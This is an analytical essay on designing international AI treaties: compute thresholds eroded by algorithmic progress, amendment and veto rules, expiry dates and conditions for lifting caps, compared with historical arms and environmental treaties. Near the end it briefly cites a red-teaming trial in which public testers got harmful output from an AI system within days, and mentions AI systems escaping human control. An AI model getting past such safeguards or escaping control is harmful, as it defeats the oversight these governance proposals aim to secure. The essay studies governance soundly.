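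All of this is an argument for revisability, specifically for giving the parties a way to tighten the cap. An outdated cap of this sort has become too loose, so a right to leave or suspend it does not restore the protection.

### When a threshold becomes too strict

The same threshold can also cover developers whom nobody meant to regulate. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warns that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more models over the threshold and so widen the law's scope. If the computing a dollar buys grows 1.3 times a year, the price of a run of 10²⁶ operations halves in a little over two and a half years. A university might eventually train an unremarkable model above the threshold, while a company with more efficient training methods produces a dangerous one below it.

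A rule is too strict if its drafters overestimated the danger. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. A treaty banning models above GPT-2's level would have been defensible given what people knew in early 2019, but it would have prohibited nearly everything people now use language models for.

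David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what controls it needs. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commission could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities over the next 50 years, and by then people depended on driving.

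The Collingridge dilemma is that a new technology is easiest to regulate before its effects are understood, and harder to regulate once they are. With AI, there is less time between these two stages. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 responds by requiring companies to disclose evidence that later policy can use. This is sensible while little is known, and a mistaken disclosure rule does limited harm. But it does not solve the problem of regulating later, because companies can become richer and harder to regulate while the state collects its evidence.

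Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. This works well when errors show up in time to correct them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would answer that some errors with AI can't be corrected, and that to avoid those they would accept a rule that is too strict for years. Scher and colleagues follow this reasoning in choosing a low threshold, since nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities.

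### Lobbying over the number

If a regulator has to keep updating a number, companies have regular opportunities to argue for a higher one. A rule's scope can also shrink before it becomes law, as happened with SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an amendment that limited the bill to developers with over $100 million in yearly revenue, to spare startups. By September 2025, legislators had raised that threshold to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

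The final version is not necessarily worse, since the $500 million test may well direct the duties at the right companies. But this does show that opponents paid attention to who could change the definition as well as to the definition itself. They had good reason to, because when efficiency gains loosen a fixed threshold every year, companies only have to prevent a cut rather than win an increase.

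The same fact weakens the case for keeping the threshold fixed as a defence against lobbying. At sixfold a year, a regulator who gives in and doubles the threshold does as much damage as one who leaves it unchanged for just under five months. Drafters can also make the threshold easy to lower and hard to raise. Miotti's treaty takes a similar approach. It states that the thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve, and it would let an international agency lift the ban only on compelling evidence that the agency can build human-level AI safely.

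### Slowing the research

Another way to keep a threshold current is to slow the progress that makes it obsolete. Scher and colleagues would cap the size of training runs and also restrict research on AI algorithms, because they expect that models would otherwise keep improving under the cap.

Their own numbers show why they need to. They would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, which is half of what the ban allows and one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. But with sixfold yearly gains, in about three years a model trained on those chips for a year would match one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. This would probably take longer on such a small cluster, because some gains depend on scale. BackslashN used Kaplan's figures to raise a similar worry, that unmonitored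 computation may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

How much a research limit would help depends on what drives the progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If a treaty cut the computation available for research by 90% and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 35% of its former rate. The yearly gain would drop from sixfold to 1.9-fold, and over two years a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of 3.6 instead of 36. But AI systems do a growing share of research work, and in this model a 6.6-fold increase in labour would cancel the effect of the cut. Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, but argues that growth in research computation accounts for more of the acceleration than METR,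 an organisation that evaluates AI models, had allowed. He argues that this favours rules restricting such computation.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a recommendation that California have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendation came less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53.

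Any such rule needs a definition of the forbidden research, which is hard to write. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel what they are doing. The simplest one, they note, would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and product development, and accept that the definition will still wrongly cover some harmless projects. Companies could dispute each exemption, much as they could dispute the counting rules for a compute threshold. Compliance is also harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but the approach in Scher and colleagues relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers are working on. A research ban would therefore keep the threshold useful for longer, but give each government less assurance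 that its rival was complying.

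## Amendment rules: who may change what, and by what majority

If better algorithms loosen a compute cap sixfold a year, someone has to be able to lower the cap at about the same pace. The amendment procedure determines whether anyone can, because it sets who may propose a change, how many have to agree, and whether the change binds those who opposed it.

### From unanimous ratification to silent consent

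The table runs from the hardest procedure to the easiest, with one treaty as an example of each.

| Procedure and example | Who proposes | Who decides | Whom it binds | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus and ratification: the Arctic agreement on oil spills | Any party | Every party agrees and then completes its domestic approval | Every party | As long as the slowest party needs, plus 120 days |
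| Qualified majority and ratification: the UN climate convention | Any party | Three-quarters vote for it, then three-quarters ratify | Only parties that ratify | Often years |
| Tacit acceptance: SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety | Any party | Two-thirds vote for it, and it takes effect unless enough parties object | Every party except those that object | 18 to 24 months |
| Binding adjustment: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Any party | Two-thirds, including majorities of both developed and developing countries | Every party | Six months' notice before the vote, and about six months after it |
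| Technical change: the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | The Executive Council recommends it, and it passes unless a party objects | Every party | About a year |

Ratification causes most of the delay in the top two rows. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for 2013 to 2020 and needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties. Governments adopted it in December 2012, and it came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

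The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had an even worse record with the 1960 version of SOLAS. According to the IMO's *Conventions* page, none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the technical annexes takes effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within two years. The IMO's safety committee can shorten that period to one year. Amendments to the IMO's own constitution still take effect only if enough governments accept them. *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*, in The Ratification of Maritime Conventions, records that one set of changes from November 1993 came into force nine years later.

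Silence counts as consent only after governments have adopted an amendment, so opponents can focus on blocking adoption. In April 2025, IMO members agreed on the design of a Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard and a carbon price for ships. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that members approved a weaker text this month but put off adoption again, and that talks will continue in 2027. Even if members adopt it in the first half of 2027, it would not take effect until January 2029, according to the timetable in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

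Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote. The change binds all parties, including those who voted against it, with no ratification or right to object. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1999. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed that to a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. The parties reached these decisions by consensus, but a government that knows it can lose a vote has less reason to hold out. Adding a new group of chemicals to the protocol's lists takes an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

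Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention also has a slow route and a fast one. An ordinary amendment fails if a single party votes against it, and every party that voted for it has to ratify it. Changes to the lists of chemicals, and technical or administrative changes to most other annexes, go to the 41-state Executive Council. The Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, an approved change binds all parties 180 days after notification. If one objects, the proposal goes to the full conference, where two-thirds can approve it. The drafters did not allow the fast route for challenge inspections, in which one state demands the inspection of a suspicious site in another.

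Even the fast route can be slow when the subject is contentious. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. After an objection, the proposal to list such agents went to the full conference, which approved it in November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Over the same period, a fixed compute cap would have loosened more than fiftyfold if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

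### Which procedures states choose

Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half (335) had their own amendment rules. These agreements contained 491 procedures, because many had one for the main text and another for the annexes.

The two researchers compared the procedures on three qualities. Control is the power of a single state over changes to the treaty. Adaptability is how easily states can get a change they want, and flexibility is how easily a state can have itself excused from one. They ended up with four types:

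| Type | What a state can do if it opposes a change | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Block it for everyone | 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Block it for everyone, or let the others go ahead without it | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | Stay out of it | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | Accept it or leave the treaty | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

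Agreements without any amendment rules averaged only 0.10 amendments. The figures can't establish that a soft majority makes a treaty adaptable, because drafters who expected frequent updates to a list of chemicals would have chosen an easy procedure for that reason. More than half of the procedures written specifically for annexes are soft majorities.

States rarely let a majority bind everyone, and mostly on minor matters when they do. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, two-thirds of the parties can impose an amendment on the rest only if it creates no new obligations. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lets amendments bind states that never accepted them, but each of its original parties, the only ones that could have carried out the banned nuclear tests, has a veto. Bélanger and Morin found a few treaties that let a majority impose important changes, but the parties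 had never amended any of them.

The United States and Russia belong disproportionately to agreements with hard vetoes. China more often joins soft-majority agreements, partly because it tends to join large treaties and avoid small ones. A compute cap would depend on very few states, each with a lot to lose, so its members would probably insist on vetoes too.

*Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, an earlier study by Boockmann and Thurner, helps explain why states guard the main text so closely. They coded 400 texts, comprising 102 treaties and their protocols, annexes and appendices. A third of the main treaties allowed amendment by majority, 28% required unanimity or consensus, and 39% had no specific rule. Only 3% of the main treaties let an amendment take effect automatically unless states objected, compared with 71% of the appendices to annexes. Drafters already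 put details where they are easier to change, as the EU did with its compute threshold.

Boockmann and Thurner think states want strict amendment rules when a treaty makes them spend money they can't get back. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea and let shipowners choose how to comply. Its 1973 successor required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, a wasted expense if the treaty collapses. A government whose companies have paid for such equipment does not want a majority to be able to remove the benefits by amendment.

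This could explain why the 1990s treaties in Boockmann and Thurner's sample had less flexible rules than those from the 1970s. But Bélanger and Morin, who studied far more treaties, found no trend in the design of the procedures. Boockmann and Thurner selected treaties that experts considered important and counted every annex separately, so a few treaties with many annexes weigh heavily in their results. They also left a proper test of the explanation to others.

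With AI, governments could fear votes to raise the cap as well as votes to lower it, much as companies do. A country that has shut down data centres loses if the others raise it, and one whose companies have just built data centres loses if the others lower it.

### One treaty, several sets of duties

When objectors can stay out of an amendment, the new text applies among the states that accepted it, while the old text still governs their relations with the other parties. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 substances, and its parties later added 20. When Bélanger and Morin checked, China had accepted 11 of the additions, India eight and Australia none.

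They suggest measuring the damage from a rejected amendment by counting the pairs of states still governed by the old text. Six parties make 15 pairs. If one party rejects the amendment, five pairs stay under the old text, and if two reject it, nine do. By this count, a large treaty seems fairly safe. Finke's compute cap, with China and the 32 members of NATO as parties, has 528 pairs, and one refusal to accept a lower limit would leave only 32 of them under the old limit.

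But if China is the state that refuses, those 32 pairs are the reason the treaty exists. A country that bans a pollutant benefits from its own ban even if a neighbour stays out, whereas one that accepts a lower compute cap while its main rival keeps the higher one puts itself at a disadvantage, so it would probably refuse as well. Soft majorities are therefore a reasonable choice for reporting formats and technical standards in an AI treaty, but a poor one for the cap itself.

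### Two vetoes in the draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving most parties no say. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, governs their treaty by consensus. A technical body under it can change definitions and compute thresholds, but either Council member can veto its decisions. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

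Amendments to the main text also need only the Council's consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments but don't vote on or ratify them. In Bélanger and Morin's terms, two countries have a hard veto, and the rest have less protection than under a hard majority because they take no part in the decision. The United States might also have trouble with this, because major treaty changes normally need the Senate's consent.

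Scher and colleagues write that their agreement is "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions" because the Council has to agree. This is true of an open proposal to raise the cap. If two governments would each independently accept a particular relaxation with a probability of 30%, both would accept it only 9% of the time. But the same rule also makes improvements harder to pass. If each would accept a particular cut to the cap with a probability of 70%, it would pass 49% of the time, and only 17% of the time with five Council members.

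Like companies that lobby for a looser cap, a government that wants one only has to block cuts, and under these rules it can veto them. The 30-day emergency power is too short to prevent this.

A deadlock over the cap makes the treaty weaker every year, but other parts of the draft stay strict if the American and Chinese governments can't agree. Developers of training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both countries have to approve each run. If the governments can't agree on the list, new techniques stay off it. The exception is runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval and would keep gaining from any technique that the research ban failed to suppress.

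The rules are also easier to loosen by exemption than by amendment. The technical body can exempt activities that its head considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ operations. The exemption stands unless a Council member vetoes it. A government under pressure from its own companies could let an exemption through, which is less conspicuous than voting for a higher cap.

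In their notes, Scher and colleagues also defend a high bar because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions. That concern is fair, but it means they want the veto to restrain tightening too. Their claim about resilience is correct for the treaty's text but much weaker for the level of capability that text allows.

### What the European Commission can change

The European Commission can change parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a regulation that it writes itself under powers that the Act gives it. The EU treaties allow this only for the non-essential parts of a law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the main divisions are:

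| The Commission can change by delegated act | Only new legislation can change |
|---|---|
| The threshold of 10²⁵ operations for presuming systemic risk, and the benchmarks that supplement it | The duties that follow from systemic risk |
| Individual uses on the list of high-risk systems (Annex III) | The broad areas on that list, such as education or policing |
| The criteria for designating other models as a systemic risk (Annex XIII) | The list of banned practices |
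| The contents of technical documentation (Annexes IV, XI and XII) | The fines, and the dates when duties begin |

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They cannot rewrite the text, but either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

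New EU legislation requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, but the EU needed far less time to delay some of the Act's duties in 2026.

The Act makes it easier to add a use to the high-risk list than to remove one. The Commission can add a use within one of the listed areas only if it finds that the use is at least as risky as those already there. It can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

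The compute threshold has no such bias. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But a Commission that wanted to regulate only the largest models could argue that the state of the art had moved up and raise it instead. To block the change, opponents would need a majority in Parliament or the Council within a few months.

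### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

To favour tightening, drafters can require a larger majority to raise a cap than to lower it. They can also forbid the regulator to loosen the limit at all. A 1987 US law, for example, let the Department of Energy tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but barred it from weakening them. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration replaced this with a 20% requirement, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the change. Congress could still have weakened the standard by passing another law.

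International trade law has a similar rule. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) commit to a maximum tariff on each product they have listed. A member can cut a tariff whenever it likes, but to raise the maximum it has to negotiate with the countries that would lose most, and it usually offers them lower tariffs on other products. If the talks fail, it can still raise the maximum, but those countries can then withdraw concessions of similar value.

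States may refuse to join a treaty whose limits can only get stricter. Helfer compares flexibility clauses to insurance policies and argues that they encourage more states to ratify and to accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would. States that do join may later leave if a limit is too hard to loosen. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Lifting it requires a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place. Japan tried for decades to change this and left in 2019.

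More than 160 members have joined the WTO despite its one-way rule. They could see that a concession was reversible if the member compensated the countries that lost from the reversal. In the earlier worked example, such compensation made a high exit cost much less wasteful.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted binding votes partly because they could foresee the worst result. The fast procedure applied only to listed chemicals, so a vote could at most ban those chemicals completely. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, whereas a government that believes it needs the most capable AI has no equivalent substitute.

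An AI treaty could limit tightening in a similar way. Its technical body could lower the cap by majority vote, but only by enough to offset measured gains in efficiency. A larger cut, or any increase, would need consensus. Members would then be committing to a constant level of capability. This answers much of the objection, because a state would know roughly what it was agreeing to.

The cap could also fall automatically, say to a third of its value each year, unless the Council agreed to stop it. A government that vetoed every proposal would then keep the treaty strict. The right rate is hard to choose. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the cap would still loosen by a factor of 32 over five years, compared with almost 7,800 for a fixed cap. If efficiency improved by only 9% a year, the cap would end up nearly 160 times stricter than the members had intended. A member that needed relief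 would have to get its rival's consent, and the rival could demand something in return.

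## Expiry dates, review conferences and conditions for loosening limits

A government that dislikes a cap but cannot get its rival's consent to change it may still comply if the treaty will end soon. An expiry date, known in statutes as a sunset clause, lets every party expect an end to the cap, but it also gives them a date to prepare for. Drafters must decide what happens on that date if the parties disagree.

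### Why states choose a fixed term

Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that a fixed-term commitment can be more credible than a permanent one. She reasons that uncertainty is a major cause of broken agreements, so states are less likely to break an agreement that allows for it.

Suppose a limit leaves a member worse off by 3 units a year, and breaking the treaty would mean a one-off loss of 10. Under a permanent treaty, the losses from complying would exceed 10 in less than three and a half years, so the member would do better to break it. Under a five-year treaty with three years left, the member would lose 9 by complying and 10 by breaking it, so it waits for the treaty to expire. In the random sample that Koremenos studied, uncertain states were more likely to choose fixed terms, which suggests that negotiators see this advantage.

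A fixed term also forces the parties to renegotiate. A state that wants to reopen a permanent treaty has to persuade its partners, who can refuse. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of unlimited duration, under which most countries would have given up nuclear weapons for good without knowing how the nuclear powers would behave. Italy and West Germany objected, and the final 1968 text set an initial term of 25 years.

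The end date becomes a problem when members keep to a limit mainly because they value future cooperation. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, and breaking the limit would gain the state 10 but end the cooperation. With five years left, it would lose 20 by breaking the limit, so it complies. With two years left, it would lose only 8, so it breaks the limit. The prospect of renewal can prevent this. If a new five-year term would be worth another 20, the state will comply to the last day as long as it thinks renewal is more likely than not.

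Finke expects AI developers who are confident that a cap will lapse to spend its last months preparing for bigger training runs. Much of that preparation would be lawful, because a cap on training runs does not by itself stop a company from buying chips or putting up buildings. He notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The parties might have to broaden the treaty to cover such preparations, which would make it harder to enforce. Finke adds that a known end date would let lobbyists concentrate their efforts around it.

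### How two arms treaties ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936. Any party could end it for all five, then or later, by giving two years' notice.

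Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date, 31 December 1936. Its navy had already started designing battleships far above the limit, since the treaty did not forbid design work. It began building the first of them, the 64,000-ton *Yamato*, in November 1937. Britain began building two much smaller battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended.

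Finke regards the treaty as a relative success. He is right about battleships, since between the signing and the end of 1936 the three largest navies started building only two, both British and both allowed by the treaty. But the navies turned to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and the three governments needed another treaty in 1930 to deal with them. A compute cap could similarly push developers towards better algorithms.

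New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, had a stricter end date. The two governments could extend it by no more than five years, and according to *After New START* (2026) they extended it by the full five in 2021. Keeping the limits legally binding after February 2026 would therefore have required a new treaty.

New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, well before the treaty expired, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but *After New START* reports that, according to US officials, it stayed below the limits until the treaty expired. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing the limits for another year, though without verification. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, an analysis from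 the Peace Research Institute Oslo, dismisses the offer as disingenuous.

President Trump called it a "good idea", but his government never formally answered, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia then promised to respect the limits as long as the United States did. No binding limits have replaced the treaty's. At a summit in November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

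So the end date did not cause the early rush to build that the simple model might suggest. Warheads and missiles take years to produce, and each country can watch the other's silos by satellite. A compute cap would have less protection in its final years. Satellites can find a data centre but can't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial work, so if a cap lost its inspectors three years early, the parties would mostly have to trust each other to comply.

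### Interim terms that last until the parties replace them

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under an interim agreement in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the parties aimed to bring them into force a year later. But under Article XV, the interim terms would apply until the permanent ones replaced them, however long that took.

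Intelsat's permanent agreement did not replace its interim terms until February 1973. The network kept running throughout, and its satellites covered every continent by 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the delay benefited the United States, which started with 60.1% of the votes under the interim terms and could never fall below 50.5%. The Americans expected their technological lead to shrink, so they wanted those terms to last as long as possible. The permanent agreement capped their share at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

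Europe could accept poor terms in 1964 because it expected to bargain from a stronger position later. It also had some guarantees. The interim agreement required the permanent one to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to contribute to policy. At the final conference in 1971, a two-thirds majority could also change any part of the text still in dispute.

In the Forethought study, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the best human experts at almost all paid mental work. MacAskill later drafted a treaty for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he warned that he had probably got the specifics wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Members would need the project's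 approval to train any model of their own using more than 10²⁷ operations. The terms would be interim, and members would settle permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

Renegotiating five years after AGI is a weakness, because the country that controls the project might by then be further ahead than ever. With satellites, everyone expected the leader's advantage to decline. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. MacAskill's draft also gives the leaders of the other founding members access to kill switches for the project's data centres. This more immediate power would probably do more for those members than a promise of renegotiation, particularly as the draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the renegotiation date.

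### What review conferences can and cannot do

The NPT's initial term ended in 1995. The treaty required a conference to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It did not include an option to let the treaty lapse. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote, and states without nuclear weapons obtained several promises in return, including support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

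After that, those states could no longer withhold renewal. Twenty years later the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for talks on the Middle Eastern zone. This is the drawback of making a temporary rule permanent. The extension removed any doubt about whether the treaty would last, but it also removed the best opportunity to demand something from the nuclear powers.

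The parties have never amended the NPT. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the 191 parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party that sits on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. The parties instead meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working, and adopt their conclusions by consensus.

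Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have agreed on a full final document at four of their 11 review conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the latest one failed in New York on 22 May 2026. The conference president had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to try to find a text everyone could accept. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

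That quarrel was not the only cause of the failure. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other deletions, including a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The next conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will pass between agreed documents.

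A failed review conference leaves the NPT's obligations in force, as the UN's disarmament chief pointed out afterwards. This is the advantage of separating reviews from renewal. If the treaty had needed consensus every five years to survive, it would have ended long ago.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar history, with some useful results. Its review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers organisms made with new technology. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year about laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, although for decades fewer than half did. In 1996 they agreed that the convention effectively prohibits using biological weapons, although the central ban does not mention use.

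Review conferences have not managed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol after more than six years of negotiation. The review conference that autumn broke down when the United States proposed ending the talks, and it resumed only a year later. The 2022 conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Speaking to that group this month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

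Review conferences would be a sensible place to settle questions of interpretation in an AI treaty, such as whether the computation used to improve a model after its main training run counts towards the cap. They would be poorly suited to setting the cap itself, because meetings every five years are too rare and one government with an unrelated grievance could block the decision.

### Finke's conditions for raising a cap

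Instead of setting a date, the parties could agree on a relaxation condition, which loosens the limit once it is met. Finke imagines a series of these conditions, with the compute cap rising modestly after each one is met. He found little to copy, since none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what would show that it has achieved its purpose and can end.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

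- Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try hard to satisfy it on paper.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Accuracy matters most in his scenario, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings of seven options are as follows:

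| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition: the limit stays unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one party withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents for a time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
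| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body will write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The low rating for a time limit is fair, because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. The medium rating for an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke himself says that an absence of incidents under a cap is far from clear evidence that development without one would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. He cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

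A global project would end the race between companies, but it would still have to work out when it was safe to proceed. Any state whose membership was essential could also keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

Only preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen far enough, but governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or weigh unemployment against extinction differently. Finke therefore also considers narrower questions with clearer answers. The council could require a mathematical proof that a system is safe, a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, or a system that testers cannot trick into giving harmful output.

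His own example shows how hard it would be to write a condition based on the last of these, progress in preparedness. In one developer's trial, testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. The developer then opened a challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first trial the condition for raising its cap, the cap would have gone up shortly before the system failed. Progress in preparedness deserves its high rating in principle, but no available test measures it well enough yet.

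Finke recommends that the cap apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape human control. The parties would then decide whether to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to research on the ozone layer and left the limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. He reverses the order by putting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them second.

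This is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the right conditions. But it also means he recommends an option whose accuracy he could not rate, because that depends on what the new body writes and what the governments accept.

### If the parties cannot agree

Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties consent to continue it. If they agree neither on the conditions nor on an extension by then, it would presumably lapse. In that case, a government that wants to resume large training runs only has to obstruct the negotiations.

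The treaties above dealt with disagreement in different ways:

| If the parties cannot agree | Example | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| The limit lapses | New START | A party that wants to be free of it |
| The old terms continue | Intelsat's interim agreement | A party that the old terms favour |
| A majority decides how long to extend | The NPT in 1995 | Almost nobody, though an outvoted party may leave |

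Statutes with sunset clauses also lapse by default. The US federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in September 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. A proposal in Congress would override state AI laws for three years and then lapse in the same way.

In Finke's scenario, lapse is a serious risk because the cap has 33 parties. If each were 98% likely to accept an extension, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be only 51%. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance would be 96%. The two-year extension would also achieve little if it left the cap at the same number, because better algorithms would keep loosening it in practice.

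Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default. Their draft has unlimited duration, with a review every three years. Finke lists three of their requirements for ending the halt: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The halt continues until the American and Chinese governments agree to lift it, so neither can escape it by letting talks fail.

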